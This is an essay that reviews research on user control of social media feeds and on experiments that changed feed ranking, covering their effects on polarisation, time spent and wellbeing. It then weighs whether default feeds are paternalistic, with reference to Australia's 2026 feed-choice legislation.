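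More controls don't always mean more work. Goyal and colleagues had ten people try three versions of *Pilot*, each with more features than the last, and four of them found one of the simpler versions more demanding. People got tired of not knowing whether an action would do what they meant, and of having to repair the result when it didn't. Participants disagreed about numerical weights. One set them more or less at random and wanted the system to do it, while another missed them when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word.

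Participants were also more willing to work on some feeds than others. One would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. Five of the ten said that adjusting a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. The participants were mostly people in science and technology who had volunteered for a study about customising feeds, so the average Instagram user may have even less patience.

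### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

What people want from a feed changes, and their past behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want now. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the friend moves on, but the reader's feed may keep showing content about the illness.

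Some platforms now let users ask them to remove a topic, but a user may later open an article about it. Facebook combines written requests with its other signals, so the click may weaken her request. Trattner, who studies news recommendation, argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated term unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" could still adapt to her behaviour, as long as the platform makes this clear. On this view, it is acceptable that the effect of TikTok's "Not interested" button sometimes fades when an account watches the topic again.

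He also wants people to be able to say how far a request extends. Seeing fewer disaster videos, pausing them for a month and excluding them until further notice are different requests. None of them should remove a local newspaper the reader follows or stop her from searching for its coverage. The platform should also explain what it will show instead.

The two-selves model supports giving the instruction priority over a later click, because the click may come from the impulsive self and the company can't tell from the click alone. But instructions go out of date. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work that builds up as stored rules stop matching what a person wants. Seven of their ten participants expected to check their list of preferences only every week or two, and one wanted the system to prompt them.

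An end date deals with much of this problem. Someone who pauses cooking videos for a month and regrets it after a week loses little by waiting, and she can lift the pause herself. Someone trying to stop gambling may want a block with no end date, because it is meant for the times when she most wants to watch betting videos.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Someone who thinks behaviour is the better guide can cite much of the same evidence. People describe the readers they would like to be, forget half of what matters to them and give different answers when the list of options changes. Their behaviour covers thousands of real posts, including the jokes they can't describe, and reflects changes in their interests without any extra effort. Some people are happy with a feed that learns from their behaviour. One *Bonsai* participant said they got "a really good feed on Twitter" by being careful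 about what they clicked on.

Rankings based on behaviour also do well by some measures that don't depend on clicks. When Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted, Twitter's choices did slightly better overall than the newest tweets from accounts those people followed. Allcott and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of social media use has nothing to do with poor self-control. They put the cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On this view, letting people's stated wishes overrule their behaviour would often give them a feed they approve of but enjoy less.

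This is a strong argument against making everyone write a description of their feed, but a weaker defence of ranking by engagement alone. Research cited in *Bonsai* found that Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The two-selves model shows why that figure is ambiguous. People could stay longer on the ranked feed because it is more interesting or because it is harder to put down. Their return visits don't settle the question either, since the user in the numerical example returns to a feed worth 6 to her just as she would to one worth 14. The large benefits of social media show that people would rather have it than not, but they may still want a different ranking.

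Behaviour is least useful for judging preferences that people can easily state, such as how long they want to spend on the feed and which political posts they don't want to see. It is more useful for choosing among hundreds of posts on a subject they like. Six of the ten people in the second *Pilot* study combined stated preferences and behaviour in roughly this way, setting a general direction with the broader controls and then reacting to individual posts as they read. A *Bonsai* participant who didn't want to keep editing the feed suggested a similar mixture. The user who is tired of quarrels could give replies a negative weight once and let her likes decide the rest.

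## What happens to people when their feed is changed?

A different feed might help people who scroll for longer than they want to and dislike some of what the ranking picks. Researchers have tested this by switching people to time order or by ranking certain kinds of posts higher or lower. The changes affected what people saw and often how long they stayed. Effects on political attitudes were small and appeared in only some experiments, and the two largest studies that report on wellbeing found no effect.

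### Time order on Facebook and Instagram

Platforms ran the first tests of changed feeds on their own users. After Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of accounts on a chronological feed for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with users on the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study measured what the ranking promoted, but not whether it changed users' opinions.

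In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, according to internal documents that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in his newsletter, Big Technology, in 2021. These users hid 50% more posts and engaged less, but they spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something worth reading, so Facebook earned more from showing them advertisements. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said publicly that people claim to prefer an unranked feed but engage less when they get one.

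*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where one of the lead researchers works. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a random sample of these users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others on the default.

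People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. But mobile users who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok.

Changing the feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

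None of this significantly changed people's positions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). Three months may be too short to change attitudes held for years, especially during a presidential campaign.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. Because the changes affected the ranked feed, the experiment may have compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less misinformation than usual.

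Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period overlapping the experiment. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the ranked feed than on the time-ordered one. (This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase, measured from the other side.)

As a rough calculation, suppose the time-ordered feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, so the ranked feed contained 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's total by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is only 22% less than the time-ordered feed. The correction could be smaller, because the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false election claims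 may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News. University College Dublin notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of the co-authors, though Meta says it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* adds that Meta was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods.

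The dispute weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the 2020 election, in which researchers cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms and found no measurable effect on many outcomes. The average user saw little of this content to begin with. If removing most of it made no measurable difference, a smaller gap between the two feeds probably didn't mask a large effect on attitudes. However, Meta hasn't disclosed exactly what most of the 63 changes did, so they may have affected more than misinformation.

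### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people gain one. They didn't need X's cooperation, because users could already choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

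Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used time order. The researchers randomly chose some people in each group to switch to the other feed and kept the rest where they were. This let them measure the effect of turning ranking on for people who had used time order and turning it off for everyone else. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who stayed.

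| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, but none in the second are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second comparison had three times as many people as the first, so a small sample doesn't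 explain the lack of an effect. Neither switch changed wellbeing, affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) quotes Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, who called this asymmetry their "most striking finding". The researchers attribute it to changes in whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one (27.3% against 21.5%), more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who were new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists they found there, and would still be following them if they switched back to the chronological feed. The researchers checked this by collecting the chronological feeds that people would have seen after the experiment. In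 these feeds, posts by conservative accounts were about 60% more common for people who had been moved to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Most people in their experiment had presumably used a ranked feed for years, and the chronological feed still showed them the accounts they had come to follow. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which compared X's two timelines, likewise found that people's attitudes stayed largely stable even though the news they saw changed quickly and considerably.

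Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the people who started on time order had chosen it. They were older than the others, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The political effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. X has changed its ranking a good deal since 2023, so the size and even the direction of the effect may be different now.

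If the explanation based on following is right, turning off algorithmic ranking does less than it appears to. Someone who switches to a following feed after years of ranked recommendations still follows the accounts that the ranking led her to. To undo its influence, she would also have to review the accounts she follows, which Zuckerman's planned unfollowing tool would have made easier.

### Moving hostile posts down

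Switching to time order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. A narrower experiment can change only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 election campaign, using a browser extension to re-rank the For You feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published a revised version in 2025.

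A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as partisan hostility, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. After three days without changes, for a week the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

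People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with at least three years of change in American attitudes, which shift by less than a degree a year. Two degrees on a 100-point scale is still a small difference for any one person.

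The two results are also a little hard to reconcile, because the effects were about equal in size even though one group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% and the other's rose by only 23%. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics, which may have made their effect unusually strong. Or the similarity may be a coincidence, since the margins of error run from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first effect and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second.

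In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly four points lower. When the researchers asked at the end about the emotions people had felt on social media that week, they found no significant difference, so the relief was probably brief. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent. The published version reported that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw.

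A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising too far, because the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the campaign and involved people whose feeds were already full of politics. The extension team excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political or social content.

### Six months of five different rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such an effect would last. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used an extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each person kept the platforms' normal ranking or received one of five alternatives:

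- One moved up "bridging" posts and comments, meaning those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political content with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced it with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The fifth added news from reliable and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

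Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the average person by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side but slightly cooler towards their own. Two rankings had a statistically significant effect by themselves: the one that added news and the one that both moved insults down and moved bridging posts up.

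This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passed the usual 5% significance threshold. If the ten outcomes were independent and none had really changed, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the effect was in the same direction for all five rankings and is similar to the one in the shorter experiment on X, so it is probably real, though very small.

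Time spent also changed very little. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase suggests that X's existing ranking wasn't maximizing time spent. Kinder rankings may therefore reduce time spent less than platforms fear, though the study covered only desktop use.

On average, people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media than people with the normal ranking. The difference came mainly from two rankings, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. This may be because news can be depressing and because both rankings added posts from accounts people didn't follow, possibly in place of posts they valued. Wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change significantly.

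Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three custom Bluesky feeds and assigned each of 2,000 users to one for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in time order, and the third reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with the time-ordered feed, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its readers saw their networks as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently. After the election, readers of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than readers of the engagement feed did.

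In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says people didn't leave the third feed out of boredom. The experiment couldn't test this very well, because its instructions, published with *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), required people to log in twice a day and interact with something at least three times a week. Brady also says the team made no top-down decisions about content. But according to Northwestern University's account, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which makes the fall in toxicity less surprising.

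*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which a ranking designed for collective "intelligence" made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement or random ranking did. A separate bridging ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases.

### Comparing the experiments

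| Experiment | People | Length of change | Change to the feed | Time or activity | Political effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | About 44,000 | 3 months | Time order | Substantially less time | No significant change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on current issues; polarisation unchanged |
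| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Ranking switched off | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 727 | 1 week | Fewer hostile posts | Somewhat less time in the published version | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 529 | 1 week | More hostile posts | No significant change in the 2024 version | 2.5 degrees colder |
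| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X | Gap in warmth 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Northwestern University, Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Engagement ranking instead of time order | Posting, liking and sharing unchanged | Other people seemed more hostile to the opposing party |

(The numbers of people include the comparison groups.)

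Showing posts in time order had different effects on different platforms. It increased political content on Facebook and Instagram, but on X and Bluesky the engagement-based feeds were more political. With time order, Facebook users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and X users saw more posts from news organisations. The effect depends on what a platform's ranking had been promoting or suppressing and on whom its users follow, so a law that gives everyone a following feed will have different effects in different apps.

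Neither of the experiments that gave people a platform's own chronological feed reduced affective polarisation, but moving hostile posts down the feed reduced it slightly. This may be because the posts people see matter more than the method of sorting them. For someone who wants a less hostile feed, filtering out hostile posts looks more promising than switching to chronological order.

All the experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because journalists, politicians and other prominent users would have a reason to post differently. But if only a few percent of users chose a kinder ranking, people would have little reason to change what they post, so the small effects in these experiments may be a better guide to what an opt-in feed could achieve.

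### Assigned feeds and chosen feeds

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which feed each person got. That is the right way to find out how a ranking affects the average participant, but a law or tool that offers a choice will mainly affect the people who take it up, and they may react quite differently.

Suppose that 10% of users would choose time order and that it would raise their satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations, while everyone else would lose 0.05 by switching. If researchers assigned time order at random, the average effect would be 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.005. They would report that time order makes no difference to satisfaction, even though it would greatly help the people who wanted it. But the people most eager to change their feeds might also be the ones who benefit least, since they may already follow sensible accounts or may want a feed that confirms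 their views.

Comparing people who choose time order with people who don't wouldn't solve this. On X, people who had chosen time order already differed from the others before the experiment began, and they used the site more often.

Some studies have let people design their own feeds, but they were too short or too small to measure how doing so affects wellbeing or attitudes. The re-ranking test by Kolluri and colleagues lasted only ten minutes. People used *Bonsai* for between 6 and 25 days, which is long enough to show how they build a feed but not how it affects them. The trial by Barua and colleagues had a comparison group but only 15 people in all, so it could reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.5 standard deviations, more than 50 times the effect on polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Goyal and colleagues say their own tests were too brief to show whether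 people would keep using such controls or whether the feeds would stay better.

Two other projects had narrower aims. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested whether people can recognise a feed re-ranked by values they chose. People need this ability to use sliders well, but recognising a feed doesn't mean they benefit from it. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026) examined how merely being offered control affects people's experience. Everyone judged identical posts, so the experiment can isolate the appeal of having a choice, but it can't measure the effects of a better feed.

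The closest thing to a large experiment on choice is the study of time limits by Allcott and colleagues, who gave a random group the *option* of setting limits and let people decide whether to use it. Researchers could do the same with feeds by offering a lasting choice to a random half of users and then comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other. If 20% of the first half took the offer and the whole half spent six minutes less a day on the app, the people who accepted would have cut their use by an average of 6 ÷ 0.2, or 30 minutes. (This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who declined it.)

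A rougher test is possible in the Netherlands, where Facebook and Instagram have had to remember users' choice of a non-profiled feed since January 2026. Researchers could compare changes in use there with changes in neighbouring Belgium. Bugs delayed the change until mid-March for 4% of Dutch users, who could serve as a second comparison group unless the bugs made them unrepresentative. Both comparisons would require usage data that Meta holds.

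Australia could produce better evidence when platforms start asking people which feed they want. Hutchinson suggests that other countries may watch its plan to see how well such changes work. But if platforms ask everyone in the same week, there will be no comparison group. The Australian government could fix this by having platforms ask randomly chosen groups a month or two apart, and by requiring them to give independent researchers the results.

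## Is it paternalistic to choose a feed for people?

The people in those experiments had agreed to let researchers choose their feeds for a while. Platforms choose a default feed for billions of users without asking them, and some Australian politicians wanted to impose a different one by law. Each side accuses the other of deciding what is good for adults who can decide for themselves.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition of paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Roughly, an act towards another person is paternalistic if it:

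- interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy,
- lacks that person's consent, and
- rests only on a belief that it will benefit that person.

### Three possible paternalists

A platform that overrides a user's setting interferes with her choice without her consent. Meta did this on Facebook in the Netherlands by returning people to a profiled feed at every new session. This was paternalistic if Meta did it because it believed users would be happier with that feed. If Meta did it to show them more advertisements, it was acting in its own interest, which is no easier to defend.

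A state that made every app open on an unranked feed would restrict companies to benefit their users. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because the people whose liberty the state limits aren't all people it is trying to help. Banning the sale of a dangerous product is another example. But a government may also want to protect people other than users, and then paternalism is only part of its motive. In December 2025, eight independent members of Australia's parliament asked for a default feed without personalised recommendations. Their letter stressed violence against women and social division, which are mostly harms to people other than the user (Independent Members of Parliament, 2025).

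A designer may also offer a feed that is meant to be healthier. Someone who adds MySky to her Bluesky account has agreed to a ranking that favours constructive posts, and she can lower that weight or remove the feed, so offering it isn't paternalistic. It would be paternalistic for Facebook to give everyone the same ranking without telling them because it thought kinder posts were good for them.

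### The platforms' case

The companies' best-known argument is that people ask for a chronological feed but use it less than a ranked one. The 2020 election experiments confirmed that use falls. But the companies must also assume that people use a feed more because it serves them better, which is partly a judgement about what is good for users. Hutchinson questions whether a fall in engagement is bad, since it may only mean that people scroll less.

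Ranking also saves effort. In May 2022 Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy Twitter, told its users to switch to the latest tweets because the algorithm was manipulating them "in ways you don't realize". Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, replied that the company had designed it "simply to save you time" when users had been away from the app. Dorsey had a point, since people in Facebook's 2018 test scrolled for longer without ranking. By January 2023 Musk owned Twitter, and it was pushing people towards its ranked feed. Whether the time saved is worth the loss of control is a value judgement that users can make for themselves.

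Nick Clegg, then in charge of Facebook's global affairs, gave a more openly paternalistic defence on CNN in October 2021. He said that people would see more hate speech and misinformation without the algorithms, because they work like a spam filter. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports a similar argument from a company that says it recommends less borderline content and promotes authoritative sources on news and health. The evidence only partly supports Clegg, because Facebook's time-ordered feed in 2020 was less trustworthy than the ranked one but more civil. In any case, a platform could keep filtering hate speech and misinformation while letting people turn off ranking by engagement.

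Most people never change their settings, so a platform has to choose a feed for them. Some evidence suggests that platforms have chosen what most of them want. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, a collection of expert comments, Lisa Harrison of Flinders University cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries. Only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if a platform offered the choice, and another quarter didn't know.

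If a default should match what most people would choose, the survey result favours the platforms. But the survey was about personalised recommendations, not ranking by engagement. A feed could be personalised without giving any weight to angry replies.

### Autonomy, self-control and money

Chanel Contos, who founded the Australian group Teach Us Consent, says that feed choice puts autonomy "back into the hands of individuals". In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. A user who is tired of political quarrels exercises this capacity when she notices that she keeps replying to them and decides to see fewer. A feed that keeps showing her quarrels because she replies to them gives priority to the desire she has rejected.

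The autonomy argument depends very little on facts about feeds. It would hold even if a user enjoyed the ranked feed more than the one she chose, because the value lies in her making the decision. But her right to have that choice respected doesn't entitle her to any feed she can describe. A bookshop interferes with her autonomy if it swaps the book in her bag, but not if it doesn't stock the novel she wants. So autonomy is a strong argument against resetting her feed and a weaker one for requiring platforms to let her give replies a weight of −1. The case for requiring it is stronger if she can't switch platforms without losing touch with her friends.

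Some people want a feed that resists their impulses. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Someone who blocks betting videos is asking for something similar. If the platform refuses to unblock them at midnight, it denies her what she wants at that moment, but she agreed to this beforehand. A delay, like the one in the time limits Allcott and colleagues tested, may be a good compromise because it lets people change their minds, but not on impulse.

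The factual premise here is that people scroll more than they want to, which is true of many users but far from all. The value premise is that their calmer wishes should take priority over what they want in the moment. Not everyone will agree, since a person's late-night taste for silly videos may be as much a part of her as her plan to read about economics.

Another reason for users not to defer to a platform is that it earns more when they see more advertisements, whereas a paternalistic doctor is at least trying to help the patient. DiResta and Kramer point out that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to a set of new features for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of nearly all American states.

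A company's profit motive is a reason to doubt what it says about its users' wishes until it publishes the data. It doesn't show that the feed is bad, since a business can make money by giving people what they want. Ranking also doesn't always earn more. In its 2018 test, Facebook made more money from the users whose feeds were unranked. The important question is how often the most profitable order differs from the one users would choose, and the companies hold most of the evidence needed to answer it.

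### Can any default be neutral?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good doesn't justify forcing her to do something, partly because she usually knows her circumstances better than officials do. A government can't tell whether a particular user wants her friends' photos or strangers' carpentry videos. Rashika Bahl, a researcher quoted by Scimex, notes that people who have moved to another state or country may want recommendations suited to their new surroundings. If feeds showed only followed accounts by default, these people would have to find a setting to get back the feed they liked. A mistake in the law would affect everyone, not just one platform's users.

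Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein answer this kind of objection in *Nudge* (2008) by imagining the director of a school cafeteria who finds that children choose more of whatever food comes first. She could arrange the food to make the children healthier, to match what they would have picked anyway, to make the most money, or at random. But she has to put it in some order, just as an app has to open on something. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she may as well steer people towards what is good for them, as long as they can easily choose something else. They call this "libertarian paternalism".

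Defaults can have large effects. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% agreed, so the opt-out version came closer to what people chose when they had to decide.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that influence nobody intended differs from a deliberate attempt to exploit people's inertia. They accept that some nudges are justified, but each needs a justification beyond the fact that people are always under some influence. This seems right, and it applies to companies as well as governments. A platform that chose its default to increase engagement can't defend that choice by saying it had to choose something.

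A default feed might be justified if most people would choose it if asked. The survey Harrison cites suggests that this favours a personalised feed. A default might also be justified if it does little damage to the people it doesn't suit. This may favour a following feed, because people probably notice sooner when a feed bores them than when it absorbs them.

Suppose that 20 people in 100 want a following feed and 55 want recommendations, leaving aside those who don't know. If everyone started on a following feed and 90% of those who wanted recommendations switched, five or six of the 55 would stay on the wrong feed. If everyone started on a ranked feed and only 30% of those who wanted a following feed switched, 14 of the 20 would stay on the wrong feed. These switching rates are guesses, but researchers could measure the real ones. Even then, someone would have to decide whether getting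 eight or nine more people onto the feed they want is worth making about 50 others change a setting.

### Opt-in or opt-out in Australia

Australians argued about this for a year. Chanel Contos wanted platforms to keep recommendations off until users turned them on, according to The Greek Herald's *Chanel Contos calls for opt-in algorithms to protect young people online*. The independent members called this "flipping the default". In April 2026 the Greens introduced a bill to require this, announced in *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026). The government chose instead to have platforms ask each user.

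| Who | Position | Factual premise | Value premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Platforms must ask people which feed they want | People will understand the question | Adults may choose a feed that is bad for them |
| Greens | No recommendations until the user turns them on | Platforms will otherwise bury or complicate the choice | Profiling people requires their active consent |
| Fix Our Feeds | First wanted recommendations off by default; now accepts a compulsory question | Recommendations show young men misogynistic content they weren't looking for | Companies should ask before they recommend |
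| Opposition | Opposed the whole bill | Broad legal duties will make platforms remove lawful posts | Politicians shouldn't decide which lawful speech is harmful |
| Many academic experts | Would prefer recommendations off by default | Few people change a default | Companies should bear most of the responsibility for safety |

At the press conference launching the draft law, a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese how likely people were to stop doomscrolling. According to the Australian Government transcript, he answered, "Ministers shouldn't decide these things. People will", and said that if people wanted to doomscroll, that was up to them.

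The Australian notification is close to what philosophers call soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may stop him to warn him, but should let him cross if he understands the danger and still wants to. The notification would similarly stop people and then let them carry on. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that even asking people to choose can be paternalistic, because some would rather not have to, but being asked once per app is a small imposition.

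The Greens' argument was mainly about consent. In *Greens urge Government to move quickly and pass serious algorithm regulation* (2026), Senator Sarah Hanson-Young said that people "should actively choose to be tracked and fed algorithmically curated content". A rule that a company must ask before using someone's data isn't paternalistic, because it leaves the decision to that person. But consent doesn't justify everything an unranked default would do. If the default were a strict following feed, even a list of the day's most popular posts would be off until the user asked for it, though it needs no personal data.

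The Greens wanted recommendations off by default, but the concessions described in The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) don't include that requirement. Teach Us Consent's *Fix Our Feeds* nevertheless claims success and calls the government's plan consistent with opt-in, because platforms must "ask rather than assume". Even campaigners for choice disagree about how to order the alternative, a feed of accounts the user follows. The independent members had asked for chronological order, but *Fix Our Feeds* says this isn't necessary, since brands that post often could crowd out friends and family.

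The opposition's complaint was about who would hold the power. In *Doorstop, Parliament House, 14 August 2026*, Henderson (2026) cited "compelling evidence" that Australians needed better control of the algorithm. In September, the opposition rejected the government's draft in Henderson, Taylor and Canavan's *Coalition opposes Labor’s Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*. Senator Matt Canavan said he didn't trust the big technology companies, "but the answer is not to trust the Labor Party instead". The opposition also objected that the draft didn't guarantee the choice of feed, and that thousands of small businesses rely on recommendations to find customers. Cove reports in *Anthony Albanese social media laws spark clash* that the opposition accused the government of a "digital duty of control".

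That phrase, like the charge of censorship, doesn't describe the feed choice well. The complaint was stronger against the minister's proposed power to name new kinds of harmful content. In October the government dropped that power and left such additions to Parliament, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026). The opposition still voted against the bill, and the minister will still write the rules on feed choice.

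Most of the experts cited in Pearlman (2026), *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, preferred opt-in but thought it would have been more divisive and would have provoked a fierce backlash from social media companies. Dali Kaafar, who runs a cyber security centre at Macquarie University, called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea". He wants the safer setting to be the default, and he wants limits on what the ranking may optimise for.

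The practical difference between these positions depends on what happens when someone closes the notification without answering. Suppose half of users do this and the rest choose in the same proportions as the survey respondents, excluding those who didn't know. If closing the notification keeps the ranked feed, about 13% of users end up on the following feed. If closing it switches them, about 63% do. If the app requires an answer and everyone chooses in those same proportions, the figure is about 27%. A plan that treats silence as a yes is an opt-out with a reminder, even if the government calls it something else. Requiring an answer, with neither option selected in advance, would fit the government's reasoning best.

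The wording matters too. Caitlin McGrane of RMIT University says in Secomb's *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned* that cookie pop-ups annoy people, don't really work and give an "illusion of control". Apple's experience suggests a prompt can work. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta told investors that this change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. But Apple controlled the buttons on that prompt, and people who refused tracking could keep using the same app. Under the Australian plan, platforms would send the notification themselves, and people who opted out would see a very different feed. Harrison therefore wants the law to specify the notification's design and the eSafety Commissioner to test it.

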